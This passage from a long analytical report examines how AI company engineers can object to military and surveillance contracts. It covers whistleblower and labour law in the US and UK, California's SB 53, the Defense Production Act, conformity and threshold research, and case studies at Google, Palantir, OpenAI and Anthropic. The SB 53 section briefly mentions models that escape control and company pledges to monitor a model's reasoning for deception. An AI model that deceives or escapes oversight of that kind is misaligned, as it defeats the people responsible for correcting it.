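If the engineer in California refuses the assignment, her company can normally dismiss her. One exception is that the state's labour code forbids retaliation against employees who refuse to take part in an activity that would break the law. She would need to identify a specific law that the work would violate, and "any lawful use" clauses make one hard to find because the customer has promised, on paper, to do nothing illegal.

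Refusing together with colleagues may not help much. American law protects many strikes over working conditions, but generally not a partial strike, in which employees keep working and being paid while declining some of their tasks. Ten engineers who walk out over their duties may therefore be safer than ten who keep working on everything except the military project, which is what most conscientious objectors want to do. The rule makes sense from the employer's side, because otherwise employees could choose their own duties while drawing full pay.

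In London, an employer can treat an employee's refusal as misconduct if the instruction was lawful and reasonable. If the employer dismissed her, a tribunal would ask whether a reasonable employer might have done the same. The answer might depend on whether the company had hired her for civilian work and whether it had considered moving her to other work.

If an employee's belief is protected, the company has more to justify, but the employee can still lose. Lillian Ladele, a London registrar, refused on religious grounds to conduct civil partnerships for same-sex couples. Her council disciplined her, and she lost in the Court of Appeal in 2009 and the European Court of Human Rights in 2013. The courts accepted that the council could require all its registrars to serve everyone equally. An AI developer could not rely on that reason, and the revenue from a customer is a weaker one. But it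 could argue that it needs staff it can assign to any project, especially if few of them have the necessary skills.

### Giving the contract to a reporter

Whistleblower laws protect people who reveal wrongdoing, so the engineer must first show that the document reveals some. A contract that permits only lawful uses is not by itself evidence of a crime, even if she finds it objectionable. Evidence of an unlawful use would be on the customer's network, which she normally cannot see.

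The main American statute is section 4701 of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*. It forbids defence contractors to punish employees who disclose what they reasonably believe is evidence of one of the following:

- gross mismanagement or gross waste of the department's money;
- abuse of authority relating to a contract;
- a violation of law related to a contract, including how the company won it;
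- a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

Moral objection is not on the list, and "abuse of authority" does not cover it. The statute defines that term as an arbitrary act "inconsistent with the mission of the Department of Defense" or with successful performance of a contract. An engineer who thinks the mission itself is wrong has nothing to report under that definition. She has a better case if tests showed that the model misidentified civilians and the company hid the results from the Pentagon. That could be evidence of a danger or a breach of the contract, whether or not she also opposed the war.

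Under the statute, an employee may report to a member of Congress, an inspector general, the Government Accountability Office, a Pentagon official who oversees the contract, law enforcement, a court, or someone at her company responsible for investigating misconduct. The list does not include journalists. If the company retaliates, the Pentagon's inspector general should report within 180 days, or up to 360 if she agrees to an extension. The Pentagon can then order the company to reinstate her with back pay. If it denies relief or takes too long, she may sue and ask for a jury.

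A company also cannot justify punishing her by saying that a Pentagon official asked for it, unless the official had the authority to order the punishment and left the company no choice. This matters when the customer objects to a disclosure more strongly than her manager does. For contracts with other agencies, such as those that enforce immigration law, the U.S. Code's *Enhancement of contractor protection from reprisal for disclosure of certain information* gives similar protection.

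Section 4701 does not apply to the intelligence agencies, or to anything an employee learned while her company was providing services to one. The exclusion covers work for the National Security Agency, which is an intelligence agency as well as part of the Pentagon. Other rules protect intelligence contractors' staff who report through approved channels, such as an inspector general or the congressional intelligence committees. AI employees therefore have the fewest places to report mass surveillance, the use many of them fear most.

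British law allows some disclosures to journalists. The Employment Rights Act 1996 covers information about crimes, breaches of legal obligations, dangers to health or safety and several other kinds of wrongdoing, wherever in the world they occur. An employee must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest. Before going to the press, she must usually have told her employer or an official body, or have good reason to fear retaliation or a cover-up. She must not be acting for personal gain, and the disclosure must be reasonable in all the circumstances. Disclosing to a member of Parliament is easier, because the law lists MPs among the people workers may report to.

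The outcome therefore differs only in a narrow set of cases. A London engineer who had already complained internally might be able to take a contract to a newspaper and keep her legal protection if it showed that her company was knowingly helping a customer break surveillance law. Her colleague in California could safely take the same document only to officials. If the contract was merely unpopular, the law would protect neither of them.

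### Secrets and silence clauses

An engineer's legal position depends much more on whether classified information is involved than on which city they work in. Under the US Espionage Act, an unauthorised disclosure of defence secrets can bring up to ten years in prison on each count, and courts have not accepted public interest as a defence. In Britain, a contractor's employee who discloses protected defence information without authority can face up to two years in prison under the Official Secrets Act 1989. The House of Lords held in 2002 that this Act has no public interest defence. British whistleblower law does not protect a disclosure that is itself a crime.

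Even an engineer who discloses nothing needs to keep her security clearance to do classified work. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that nobody has a right to a clearance, and that an outside board could not review the substance of a decision to deny one. If she loses hers, her company may have no job for her, and she will find it very hard to prove that her opinions were the reason. Cleared employees may well know more than anyone else at the company about how the military uses a model, but they also risk the most by talking.

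Non-disparagement terms, in which an employee promises not to criticise the company, have more limited force. An agreement cannot waive the rights in section 4701. British law likewise voids a contract term to the extent that it would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure. The lifetime bans on criticising Google in some DeepMind contracts could not lawfully have prevented a report of a crime. They could still have discouraged a former employee from saying she thought the Pentagon deal was wrong, because that is criticism, not whistleblowing. California requires many such agreements to let employees discuss unlawful acts in the workplace, but this does not cover discussion of lawful government contracts.

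### Whistleblower rules written for AI

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the main American law on whistleblowing at frontier AI developers. It expanded what employees can report. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that any employee may now report a violation of the law's safety rules to the authorities. A large developer breaks those rules if, for example, it fails to follow its own published safety framework or makes materially misleading statements about catastrophic risks.

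A smaller group, called covered employees, may also report a catastrophic risk when nobody has broken a law. These are people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* calls that definition quite narrow. The Institute thinks it could be narrow or broad, because critical safety incidents include the theft of a model's weights, which everyone who works on information security helps to prevent. An engineer who adapts a model for a customer cannot be sure whether the definition covers her.

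The definition of catastrophic risk is a bigger obstacle for employees who object to security work. It covers only the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes over a billion dollars of damage. The incident must also involve a model that helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. A strike that a human officer orders on a model's advice does not qualify, even if it kills more than 50 people. The law also excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

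The California Legislature's *SB 53* requires large developers to provide a channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. Developers must update the employee every month and the board every quarter. Outside the company, the law protects reports to the state attorney general and federal authorities, but not to the press. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee notes that contractors lost their protection when legislators amended the bill, although AI companies often hire contractors to test for dangerous behaviour. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation, which would not deter one with revenue above $500 million, though a lawsuit by the employee might.

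Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, accept that the rights are unprecedented but think their value will depend on how the state interprets them. Suppose the engineer's company has published a framework promising that staff will monitor a model's reasoning for signs of deception, and nobody can do so on an isolated military network. She could argue that the company is not following its framework, which any employee may report. That would make her objection to the contract a report of a legal violation. Nobody has tested this argument, and federal secrecy rules might defeat it.

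A federal bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, would go further, protecting people who report "AI security vulnerabilities or AI violations". It aims in part to stop restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements from deterring reports to the government, according to the Office of Senator Chuck Grassley's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which also mentions a letter of support from 22 groups. The bill has sponsors in both parties, but Legisletter's *S. 1792* lists no action after its referral to a committee in May 2025. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027. Like the older statutes, the bill covers violations and dangers. Neither it nor California's rules would give employees a right to refuse lawful military work on grounds of conscience.

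### Compelling the company

The Defense Production Act gives the President two main ways to make a company supply the government (Rozenshtein 2026, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*). The government can move its order ahead of other customers', which is routine. It can also make a company accept a contract it does not want and can allocate goods and services on conditions the government chooses, a power that presidents have barely used since the Korean War.

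The second power's reach depends on what the government demands. If it demanded Claude without Anthropic's contractual limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, officials could argue that this is an existing product on new terms, which the Act's broad wording arguably allows. Anthropic could argue that it has never sold Claude without limits, and that the regulations normally let a company reject an order for something it does not supply. Rozenshtein thinks the Act's wording slightly favours the government.

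An order to retrain the model to stop refusing certain tasks would be much harder to defend, because a retrained model looks like a new product and the Act does not clearly authorise the government to demand one. Such an order might also violate freedom of speech, if courts regard training choices as expression. Since ignoring an order is a crime, a company would probably comply under protest and ask a judge within days to suspend it, though the threat of an order may be enough to change the company's mind.

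The U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders* limits the power to impose priorities to contracts "other than contracts of employment", so the engineer could still resign after such an order. If enough of her colleagues also resigned, the company might be unable to fill the order. The company would have to deal with that, but the employees would not have committed a crime by leaving. She would lose her voice in the decision, however, because petitioning executives to cancel the contract would mean asking them to break the law.

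The original 1950 Act also included powers to requisition property and settle labour disputes, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, but Congress let both expire in 1953. The Act's only recruitment scheme now is a pool of industry executives who volunteer for government service. When President Trump invoked the Act in June 2026 to increase munitions production during the war with Iran, he used a section on voluntary agreements between companies and the government, as CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* reported.

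The Act is also close to expiring. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moved the Act's end date from 30 September to 11 December 2026. It is part of the stopgap funding law that Trump signed in early September (GovCon Wire, *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*). If the Act lapses, agencies cannot issue new priority contracts until Congress renews it, though they can generally carry out existing ones, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. Congress let it lapse from October 1990 to August 1991, a period that included the whole Gulf War. An older law, the U.S. Code's *Utilization of industry*, partly fills the gap by providing for "Government possession" when a company refuses to give certain military orders precedence.

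A bill in the House of Representatives would extend the Act for five years and narrow the power to compel. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) reports that using the power would require a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency, and that a committee approved the bill by 41 votes to 0 in April. The change would probably restrain presidents less than it seems to, because they can declare national emergencies on their own authority and often have.

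### Soldiers at a factory, and injunctions against strikes

The US government has gone further against workers who acted together. In June 1941, six months before the United States entered the Second World War, workers at North American Aviation's plant in Inglewood, California, went on strike for higher pay. They had no objection to making warplanes. President Franklin Roosevelt had proclaimed an unlimited national emergency on 27 May, and the plant built a large share of the country's military aircraft. The strikers refused when their union's national leaders told them to go back to work.

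On 9 June Roosevelt ordered the army to take over the plant. About 2,500 soldiers with fixed bayonets dispersed the pickets, and the draft authorities told local boards to reconsider the exemptions of men who stayed on strike. The strike collapsed within days. The government returned the plant to the company in early July, and a federal mediation board helped the workers get most of the pay rise they demanded.

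Roosevelt had no statute that clearly allowed him to seize a factory because its workers were on strike. Congress did not pass one until 1943. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled that he could not do so without authority from Congress. A President who wanted to repeat the Inglewood seizure at an AI company's data centre would therefore need a law that permits it. Soldiers could secure the building and its computers, but they would be less useful for replacing research engineers than they were for clearing the picket line at Inglewood.

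The more likely tool today is an injunction. Under the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, the President can ask a federal court to halt a strike for up to 80 days if it affects a substantial part of an industry and would endanger national health or safety. The first case, in March 1948, concerned the nuclear laboratory at Oak Ridge. A "research strike" at one AI developer might not meet this test while several competitors could supply the government. The test would be easier to meet if staff at all of them stopped work together.

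Even under such an injunction, Taft-Hartley does not make it illegal for an individual employee to quit, and no court may use the act to compel her to work without her consent. British law similarly bars court orders that force an employee to work, and the emergency regulations that ministers can make under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 cannot ban strikes. A government facing a coordinated refusal by AI engineers could therefore stop their strike in the United States, at least for a while, but could not lawfully use these powers to stop individual engineers from resigning.

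## Why objections spread, last or fall silent

Few objections lead to a strike that a court could stop. Many never get beyond private conversation, because the people who hold them keep quiet or leave. Psychologists and sociologists have studied why people do this, but mostly with students in laboratories and with mathematical models, so their results apply to AI companies only by analogy.

### How much one ally helps

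In *Opinions and Social Pressure*, Asch (1955) seated seven to nine male students in a classroom and asked them to say aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. All but one were working for him, and on 12 of the 18 rounds they all gave the same wrong answer. People matching the lines without this pressure made mistakes less than 1 percent of the time. The 123 real subjects went along with the wrong answer 36.8 percent of the time, although about a quarter of them never did.

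In Asch's line-judging experiments, subjects made errors 3.6 percent of the time against one opponent, 13.6 percent against two and 31.8 percent against three, and larger majorities added little. Unanimity mattered more than the size of the majority. Errors fell to a quarter of their former level when the subject had one truthful partner, and to 9 percent when a lone dissenter chose a line that was further off than the majority's. An employee may likewise find it easier to speak once any colleague has objected, even on grounds she does not share.

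In another version of Asch's experiment, the subject's ally joined the majority after six rounds, and the subject then conformed about as often as someone who had never had an ally. Errors rose less when the ally instead left the room for an appointment. By analogy, a colleague who resigns over a contract may discourage other objectors less than one who stays and begins to defend it.

Later studies have replicated the basic result. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment with 210 people in Bern and found an error rate of 33 percent, or 25 percent when they paid one Swiss franc for each correct answer. They cite an earlier analysis of 44 close replications, which found an average error rate of 25 percent. In their own experiment, the group also influenced answers about politics. When the rest of the group had said that trade unions should have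 more power, 72 percent of subjects agreed, compared with 29 percent when the group had said no.

These subjects were mostly students among strangers, and they risked only embarrassment. Higher stakes could make an employee more or less likely to conform. Franzen and Mader describe an earlier experiment in which rewards for accuracy reduced conformity on easy tasks but increased it on hard ones. It is hard to judge whether a clause in a Pentagon contract is enforceable, so an engineer who cares about the answer may rely more on what her colleagues think. Asch's subjects also conformed less than the reputation of his results suggests. *Manufacturing Pessimism* points out that roughly 68 percent of the answers under pressure were independent.

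### Consistent minorities

The psychologist Serge Moscovici reversed Asch's design to see whether a minority could move a majority. In 1969 he and two colleagues put two confederates in a group with four real participants and showed them 36 blue slides. When the confederates called every slide green, the others said green 8.42 percent of the time, according to Simply Psychology's *Moscovici and Minority Influence in Psychology*. When the confederates said green for 24 slides and blue for 12, the others said green 1.25 percent of the time. The minority evidently had more influence when it was consistent, but even then it rarely swayed the others.

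Moscovici thought minorities had more influence in private. After the 1969 experiment, participants took a colour test alone, and those who had not given way in public were the most likely to call blue-green disks green. Moscovici and Personnaz (1980), in *Studies in Social Influence*, then looked for a change in perception itself. A person who stares at a blue slide and then at a white screen sees yellow-orange, while a green slide leaves an afterimage closer to red-purple. Participants who had heard a supposed minority call the blue slide green reported afterimages slightly nearer to red-purple. They called the effect "more suggestive than it is firmly established", and others failed to replicate it. *Majority and minority influence using the afterimage paradigm* found shifts after exposure to both majorities and minorities, and attributed them to people looking more closely.

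It is also unclear how firm a minority should be. Simply Psychology describes a mock jury in which someone working with the researchers argued for low compensation. He had no effect when he refused to change his position, but the others shifted towards it when he compromised. The usual answer is that a minority should hold to its principle and be flexible about details. That advice could fit almost any result, and organisers would find it hard to use. Leo Szilard's softer petition on the atomic bomb won only 11 more signatures in Chicago than his first.

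Prislin (2022), in *Minority Influence*, concludes from decades of research that minorities can succeed only in "a highly constrained set of circumstances". She criticizes most experiments for recording a single encounter, since social change takes time. The German socialists who opposed war credits took 16 months to grow from 15 to 40 percent of their group.

A 2018 experiment came closer to measuring how large a minority has to be to change a group's convention. Online groups agreed on a name for something, and confederates then persistently used a different one. Simply Psychology reports that groups switched once the confederates made up about 25 percent, while *Enhancing the Cohesion and Influence of Minority Opinions Through Clustering* puts the figure at about 20 percent. The letter against Project Maven, signed by five or six percent of Google's staff, fell far short of either. But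 the experiment differs from a workplace dispute, because a name is easy to change and no employer wanted to keep the old one. Employees also do not need to convert their colleagues if they can persuade the few executives who decide.

### Thresholds

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) explains how groups with almost the same opinions can behave completely differently. Its main example is a riot, but Granovetter meant the model to cover strikes and other choices in which people watch what others do. A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before she does.

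Suppose 100 employees are considering an open letter, and each will sign once a certain number of colleagues have signed. One has a threshold of 0 and will sign alone, another has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The first signature brings in the person with a threshold of 1, those two signatures bring in the person with a threshold of 2, and eventually everyone signs. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the letter would end with one signature. Management would probably conclude that one employee was unhappy and the other 99 were content, although this group is nearly identical to the one in which everyone signed.

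The same arithmetic shows how little it can take to rescue or kill a petition.

| Thresholds of the 100 employees | Signatures |
|---|---|
| One person at each number from 0 to 99 | 100 |
| The person at 1 moves to 2 | 1 |
| The person at 1 moves to 2, but an organiser talks one extra colleague into signing | 100 |
| Everyone's original threshold rises by 1 | 0 |

Let F(x) be the share of staff whose threshold is x or lower, and r(t) the share who have signed by time t. The share at the next step is r(t+1) = F(r(t)), and signing stops when F(r) = r. Granovetter also tried a group of 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve around an average of 25. If the standard deviation (a measure of how widely people differ) is below about 12.2, no more than about six people act. If it is slightly higher, nearly everyone does.

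Chance also affects whether a petition spreads. If organisers drew groups of 100 at random from a large workforce with evenly spread thresholds for signing, just over half of the groups would produce no signatures or only one. A petition could therefore fail in one company's office and succeed in another's even if staff at the two companies held the same views overall.

Some people will sign a letter only once enough others have, and a visible count, like the one on the open letter by Google and OpenAI staff in February 2026, lets them see when that has happened. But if the count stays at three, everyone can see that the letter has failed, so organisers have good reason to collect names quietly before they publish. Alex Turner's private petition at DeepMind avoided this risk, but people he had not reached could not see how many had signed.

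Anonymous signing lowers people's thresholds for joining by making retaliation harder. Asch's subjects conformed significantly less when they could write down their answers, according to *Socially Shared Feelings of Imminent Recall*. But anonymity also hides whether someone's friends have signed, and people pay more attention to friends than to others. In one of Granovetter's examples, a person will act only if at least half the group has, and 48 of 100 people have acted. She has 20 friends in the group, 15 of whom have acted. If she counts each friend twice, the total is 63 out of 120, or 52.5 percent, so she joins. With an anonymous list, she would see only that 48 of 100 had signed, and she would not join.

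Fear of dismissal raises thresholds. Granovetter expected teachers without tenure to wait for more colleagues to strike before joining them than tenured teachers would, and the same presumably applies to an engineer whose visa depends on her job. If news of a dismissal made everyone in the original group of 100 wait for just one more person, nobody would sign. But a dismissal can also give people a new grievance or make them aware of a contract, as Google's dismissals over Project Nimbus did for Sofia Liguori.

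Granovetter did not try to explain where thresholds come from, and he assumed that everyone can see what everyone else is doing. Thresholds at an AI company would also be hard to measure before a protest. His model is therefore more useful for explaining why a small petition is poor evidence of low support than for predicting the next large petition.

### Opinions people hide

The economist Timur Kuran studied what happens when people cannot see each other's real opinions. In *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), he argued that people who come to dislike their government hide it as long as the opposition seems weak. He calls this preference falsification, which he described in an interview with Persuasion as projecting a preference that differs from one's private one.

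This explains both long silences and sudden revolts. Each person who pretends to agree makes the opposition look smaller, which gives others a reason to pretend as well. A government can therefore look secure while many of its supporters would abandon it if they thought enough others would too. A minor event that makes the opposition seem slightly larger persuades a few people to speak, and their example persuades more. The communist governments of Eastern Europe fell this way in 1989, which surprised even many of their longtime opponents.

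Silence does not prove that such opposition exists, since people may say nothing because they are content. Hidden discontent is also easy to find after a revolt. Even in Kuran's theory, sudden collapses should be uncommon. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019) used computer simulations to test whether the theory could explain why they are possible but rare.

Researchers can sometimes estimate how much people are hiding. In 2022 Philipp Chapkovski and Max Schaub surveyed about 3,000 Russians on the war in Ukraine. Some received a list of statements and reported only how many they agreed with, so nobody could tell which ones. Others received the same list with support for the war added. The difference between the two groups' average totals implied that 61 percent supported the war, compared with 71 percent who said so when asked directly. Some respondents were evidently hiding opposition,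 but most supporters seem to have been sincere. Those who stayed at Yandex and kept silent may also have included both hidden opponents and sincere supporters.

Employees can leave a company more easily than citizens can leave a state, so those who privately object may quit before their opposition becomes open protest. Employees may also hide support for military work where protest is popular, as some of Google's military veterans may have done during the Maven dispute. An anonymous staff survey could test whether employees hide such support.

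### How long a crisis silences people

A war or attack can change both what people believe and what they dare to say. The best evidence comes from presidential approval ratings. George W. Bush's approval rose from 51 percent just before the attacks of 11 September 2001 to 90 percent about two weeks later, the highest Gallup had recorded. It did not fall back to about 60 percent until early 2003. His father's approval reached 89 percent at the end of the Gulf War in 1991 and was below 50 percent within a year.

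These are exceptional cases. John Oneal and Anna Bryan examined 41 American foreign policy crises between 1950 and 1985 and found that the president's approval rose by an average of less than two percentage points. Most crises therefore do little to unite the public, but an attack on the country or a large war can unite it for a year or more. The independent Levada Center recorded a rise in Russian President Vladimir Putin's approval from 71 to 83 percent in the month after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, and it was still above 80 percent years later. But criticising the war had become a crime, so that rating is harder to interpret.

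Political scientists disagree about why people rally behind a president in a crisis. One explanation is patriotism. Richard Brody emphasised that opposition politicians often stop criticising the president in the first days, partly because they lack information, so the public hears only support. If Brody is right, a single well-informed critic can matter a good deal, much as one ally did for Asch's subjects, though few people wanted to hear what Wayne Morse knew in 1964.

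Approval of a president is only a rough guide to what employees think of a contract. Engineers may approve of a war and still oppose mass surveillance, and a foreign war may give them a reason to object, as the war in Gaza did. The Google and OpenAI letter had 666 signatures when the United States began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026, and more than 200 people added their names over the next ten days. The war did not stop them from signing, though they may have been reacting to the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic.

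### What AI professionals think of military work

The number of objectors also depends on whom a company employs. The surveys all predate the disputes of 2026. In the newest, from 2021, the research organisation RAND showed software engineers and other technical staff scenarios of how the US military might use AI. RAND concluded that the divide between these workers and the military was narrower than many people assumed, according to iHLS's *AI for Military Uses*.

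In 2019 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, asked AI professionals at US companies how they felt about working on Pentagon projects. Thirty-eight percent felt positive, 39 percent neutral and 24 percent negative, including 7 percent who felt extremely negative. The title of the report, Aiken, Kagan and Page's *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (2020), quotes one respondent's reason for accepting such work and another's for refusing it. Axios' *AI talent appears open to working on defense* (2020) also mentions intellectually challenging work and the Pentagon's large budget as attractions.

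CSET contacted several thousand people but only 160 answered, so the percentages are rough. The survey also asked about Pentagon work in general, so the answers don't reflect the distinction many researchers draw between logistics and autonomous weapons. Still, open supporters outnumbered opponents, and executives who say many of their staff want to do this work are probably right.

Even so, 24 percent is far more than the share of staff who sign letters. About 1 percent of OpenAI's employees had signed the February 2026 letter by the day after the deadline. Thresholds and hidden opinion could explain much of that gap, but so could indifference, because a person can dislike military work without caring enough to sign a letter.

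Hiring and resignation change these proportions over time. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, of whom 240 dislike military work. If a tenth of those objectors leave each year and only people who accept the work replace them, about 140 will remain after five years, even though nobody has changed their mind. Dissent may weaken by more than this fall in numbers, because a single resignation can stop an objection from spreading. In Granovetter's example, if the employee with a threshold of 1 resigns, the letter again gets only one signature.

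### Objections at Palantir

Palantir, which built the Maven Smart System, is a test of how far self-selection limits dissent. Its early investors included the CIA, and people who join it know that it works for armed forces and intelligence agencies. If objectors simply avoided such employers, Palantir should have hardly any.

NPR's *Former Palantir workers condemn company's work with Trump administration* (2025) reports that thirteen former employees published a letter in May 2025 condemning Palantir's work with the administration. Weeks earlier, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had agreed to pay the company $30 million for a system to track migrants' movements. The signers included engineers, managers and a former member of the privacy and civil liberties team. They said they had joined believing in Palantir's code of conduct, under which its software should protect the vulnerable.

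Current Palantir employees objected openly in January 2026, after federal agents killed Alex Pretti in Minneapolis. "In my opinion ICE are the bad guys," one wrote in a company-wide Slack channel. Many critical posts received dozens of approving reactions, according to Futurism's *Even Palantir Staff Are Now Disgusted With ICE*, which relays reporting by Wired. Employees had chosen to work for a security contractor, but they had been learning from the news what it did for ICE. The civil liberties team responded by explaining the work internally, and an executive conceded that Palantir did not police every use of its platform.

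Palantir soon began deleting posts in that channel after seven days. A member of its cybersecurity team said this was because of leaks, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Palantir dropped its infamous manifesto a while back*. The concern was legitimate, since the company's internal messages kept appearing in the press, but deleting posts also removes the reactions that show employees how many colleagues agree with them. Palantir requires staff to sign non-disparagement agreements and forbids them to speak to the press, although a spokesperson said the company prides itself on "fierce internal dialogue" (Tangermann, in *Palantir's Employees Are in Crisis*).

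After the American strike on a girls' school in Iran, Palantir employees raised further questions, and one asked on Slack whether the company had been involved. In April the company posted a summary of a book by its chief executive, Alex Karp, which suggested that the United States should consider bringing back conscription. One employee complained that such posts made it harder to sell software abroad. In January another had worried that a future Democratic administration might cancel contracts. These two employees may have been concerned mainly about business, but commercial arguments are also the safest ones to make to an employer, and people with moral objections may prefer them.

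Few of these employees seem to have objected to defence customers as such. One former employee recalled that staff had thought they were preventing abuses, and said, "We seem to be enabling them." People who reject all military work may therefore avoid joining a security contractor, while those who accept it on conditions join and can become objectors when the customer or the government changes. Nobody has published a count of objectors at Palantir, and dozens of reactions in a company of several thousand could come from a small group or from the visible part of a larger one.

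Some people near the top sympathised with the staff, but at first they had little effect. In February a member of the privacy team told colleagues that attempts to change Karp's direction had been "largely unsuccessful". In November Karp said that the immigration crackdown had gone too far, according to Raw Story's *CEO who powered ICE's technology now says Trump's deportations went too far* (2026). President Trump had already admitted overreach by then, so Karp's view matched his customer's as well as his employees'.

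## When refusal changes a contract

Perhaps companies give way when enough of their staff object. Google provides a rough test because its employees petitioned against Pentagon work in both 2018 and 2026. Shane and Wakabayashi reported more than 3,100 signatures against Project Maven on 4 April 2018, and the total passed 4,600 by 1 June. Google's parent company, Alphabet (2018), had 85,050 employees at the end of March, so the share of staff who had signed rose from 3.6 to 5.4 percent in two months. In April 2026, when Alphabet (2026) had 194,668 employees, more than 600 people, or 0.3 percent, signed the letter against classified work. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the letter had about a thousand signatures a week later, which would raise the share to 0.5 percent. The 2018 letter therefore drew at least ten times as large a share of staff.

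The size of a protest doesn't explain every outcome, though. In 2024 about 5 percent of DeepMind's staff signed a letter about military customers, almost the same share as at Google in 2018, and won nothing. At OpenAI only about 1 percent had signed the joint letter with Google's staff by 28 February 2026, and the company tightened its Pentagon terms two days later. Microsoft's army headset contract fits the size explanation better. In *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance*, Nedzhvetskaya and Tan (2024) count 290 signatures against the contract among more than 130,000 employees, or 0.2 percent.

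| Case | Objectors and share of staff | Demand | War or emergency | Visibility of the work | Ease of replacing supplier and staff | Immediate result | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago scientists, 1945 | 70; share unknown | Offer Japan terms before using the bomb | Declared war | Secret | Their main task was finished | None | – |
| Missile defence pledge, 1985–86 | 6,500 academics; 57% of faculty in top physics departments, by organisers' count | Refuse the funds | None invoked | Public | About ten applicants per grant | Work continued; Congress gave less than requested | Next budget also fell short |
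| Google, Maven, 2018 | 4,600; 5.4% | Cancel, and never build warfare technology | Distant war | Hidden, then leaked | Rivals ready; AI staff scarce | Google let the contract lapse | Google dropped its weapons pledge in 2025 |
| Microsoft, army headset, 2019 | 290; 0.2% | Cancel | None invoked | Contract public | Staff scarce; rivals unclear | None | – |
| Google, Nimbus, 2021–24 | Nearly 200 at DeepMind (5% of the laboratory); dozens at sit-ins | End military access | War in Gaza from 2023 | Contract public, terms secret | Amazon shares the contract; Google dismissed protesters | None | – |
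| Microsoft, Unit 8200, 2025 | No reliable count | End all Israeli military contracts | War in Gaza | Secret until press reports | Amazon and Google available; Microsoft dismissed protesters | Microsoft cut off some services | No known reversal |
| Yandex news, 2022 | No count | Take the news off the home page | War that the government denied | On the home page; source list hidden | VK available; Yandex replaced leavers | None at first; sale within months | Yes, under an owner close to the state |
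| Anthropic, 2026 | Management itself | Keep two limits on use | Ultimatum, then war with Iran | Classified use, public dispute | Few approved rivals | Pentagon excluded the company | Still in court |
| OpenAI, 2026 | 93; about 1% | Keep two red lines | War with Iran | Classified use, some terms published | Few approved rivals; staff scarce | Tighter terms on surveillance | No known reversal |
| Google, classified work, 2026 | 600 to 1,000; 0.3–0.5% | Refuse all classified work | War with Iran | Classified use, terms leaked | Several rivals; top staff scarce | None | – |

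### Testing the conditions

An objection should have its best chance before a company signs a contract or when the contract comes up for renewal, because the work then goes ahead only if the company agrees to it. *Activism by the AI Community* described AI employees in 2020 as a "veto player", a group that must agree to any change. Leading American developers mostly did not work on autonomous weapons at the time, and the government needed the agreement of both managers and staff to change that. Google's Maven contract fits this pattern, because the company only had to let it expire for the work to end.

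In December 2016, 2,843 technology workers pledged not to help build a database of Muslims in the United States, in response to Donald Trump's campaign statement that he would set one up. *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability* (Boag, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) describes the pledge. Ten companies made similar commitments. Trump's administration did not pursue the plan, though it may have had other reasons.

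Early objections have also failed. Microsoft's employees objected before the company bid for the Pentagon's JEDI cloud contract, and it bid anyway. Google's staff sent their 2026 letter during active negotiations, according to The News' *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026), and Google signed the contract the same day. The change the signers were trying to prevent had already partly happened. The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* reports that Google called the contract an extension of one from November, and IBTimes UK reports that a Pentagon platform based on Google's Gemini had opened to all defence personnel by December.

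OpenAI and Microsoft, by contrast, made concessions after agreeing to the work. Like Google in 2018, they could do so fairly easily. OpenAI was still negotiating the wording of its contract with a customer that needed the company, and Microsoft could enforce its standard terms against Unit 8200. But Google would have had to break its contract to meet the demands over Nimbus.

Boag and colleagues quote a rule from the labour organiser Jane McAlevey: "High concession costs require high power." A vocal minority of janitors could win concessions that cost their employers little, while nurses who want expensive staffing levels may need a strike. Both of Google's Pentagon contracts were cheap to give up in terms of revenue alone. Maven's expected $15 million over 18 months was about 0.05 percent of Alphabet's revenue in one quarter of 2018, and the $200 million ceiling that IBTimes UK gives for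 the 2026 deals was about 0.2 percent of a quarter's revenue. But Google Cloud's quarterly revenue had grown from about $1 billion in 2017 to $20 billion, so Google had much more to lose if the government retaliated.

The government's power to punish is a plausible reason for the different outcomes. Nobody in government seems to have threatened Google in 2018. By April 2026 its executives had watched the Pentagon try to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor, and Nolan notes that Google could point to the legal and business risks of refusing. Yandex's managers refused to change the news service because they feared the state would take over the company. Anthropic refused under threat and survived, but its managers themselves wanted to refuse, and a court blocked the harshest measures. The absence of a threat isn't enough to produce a concession either, since Microsoft faced no threat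 and still kept the headset contract.

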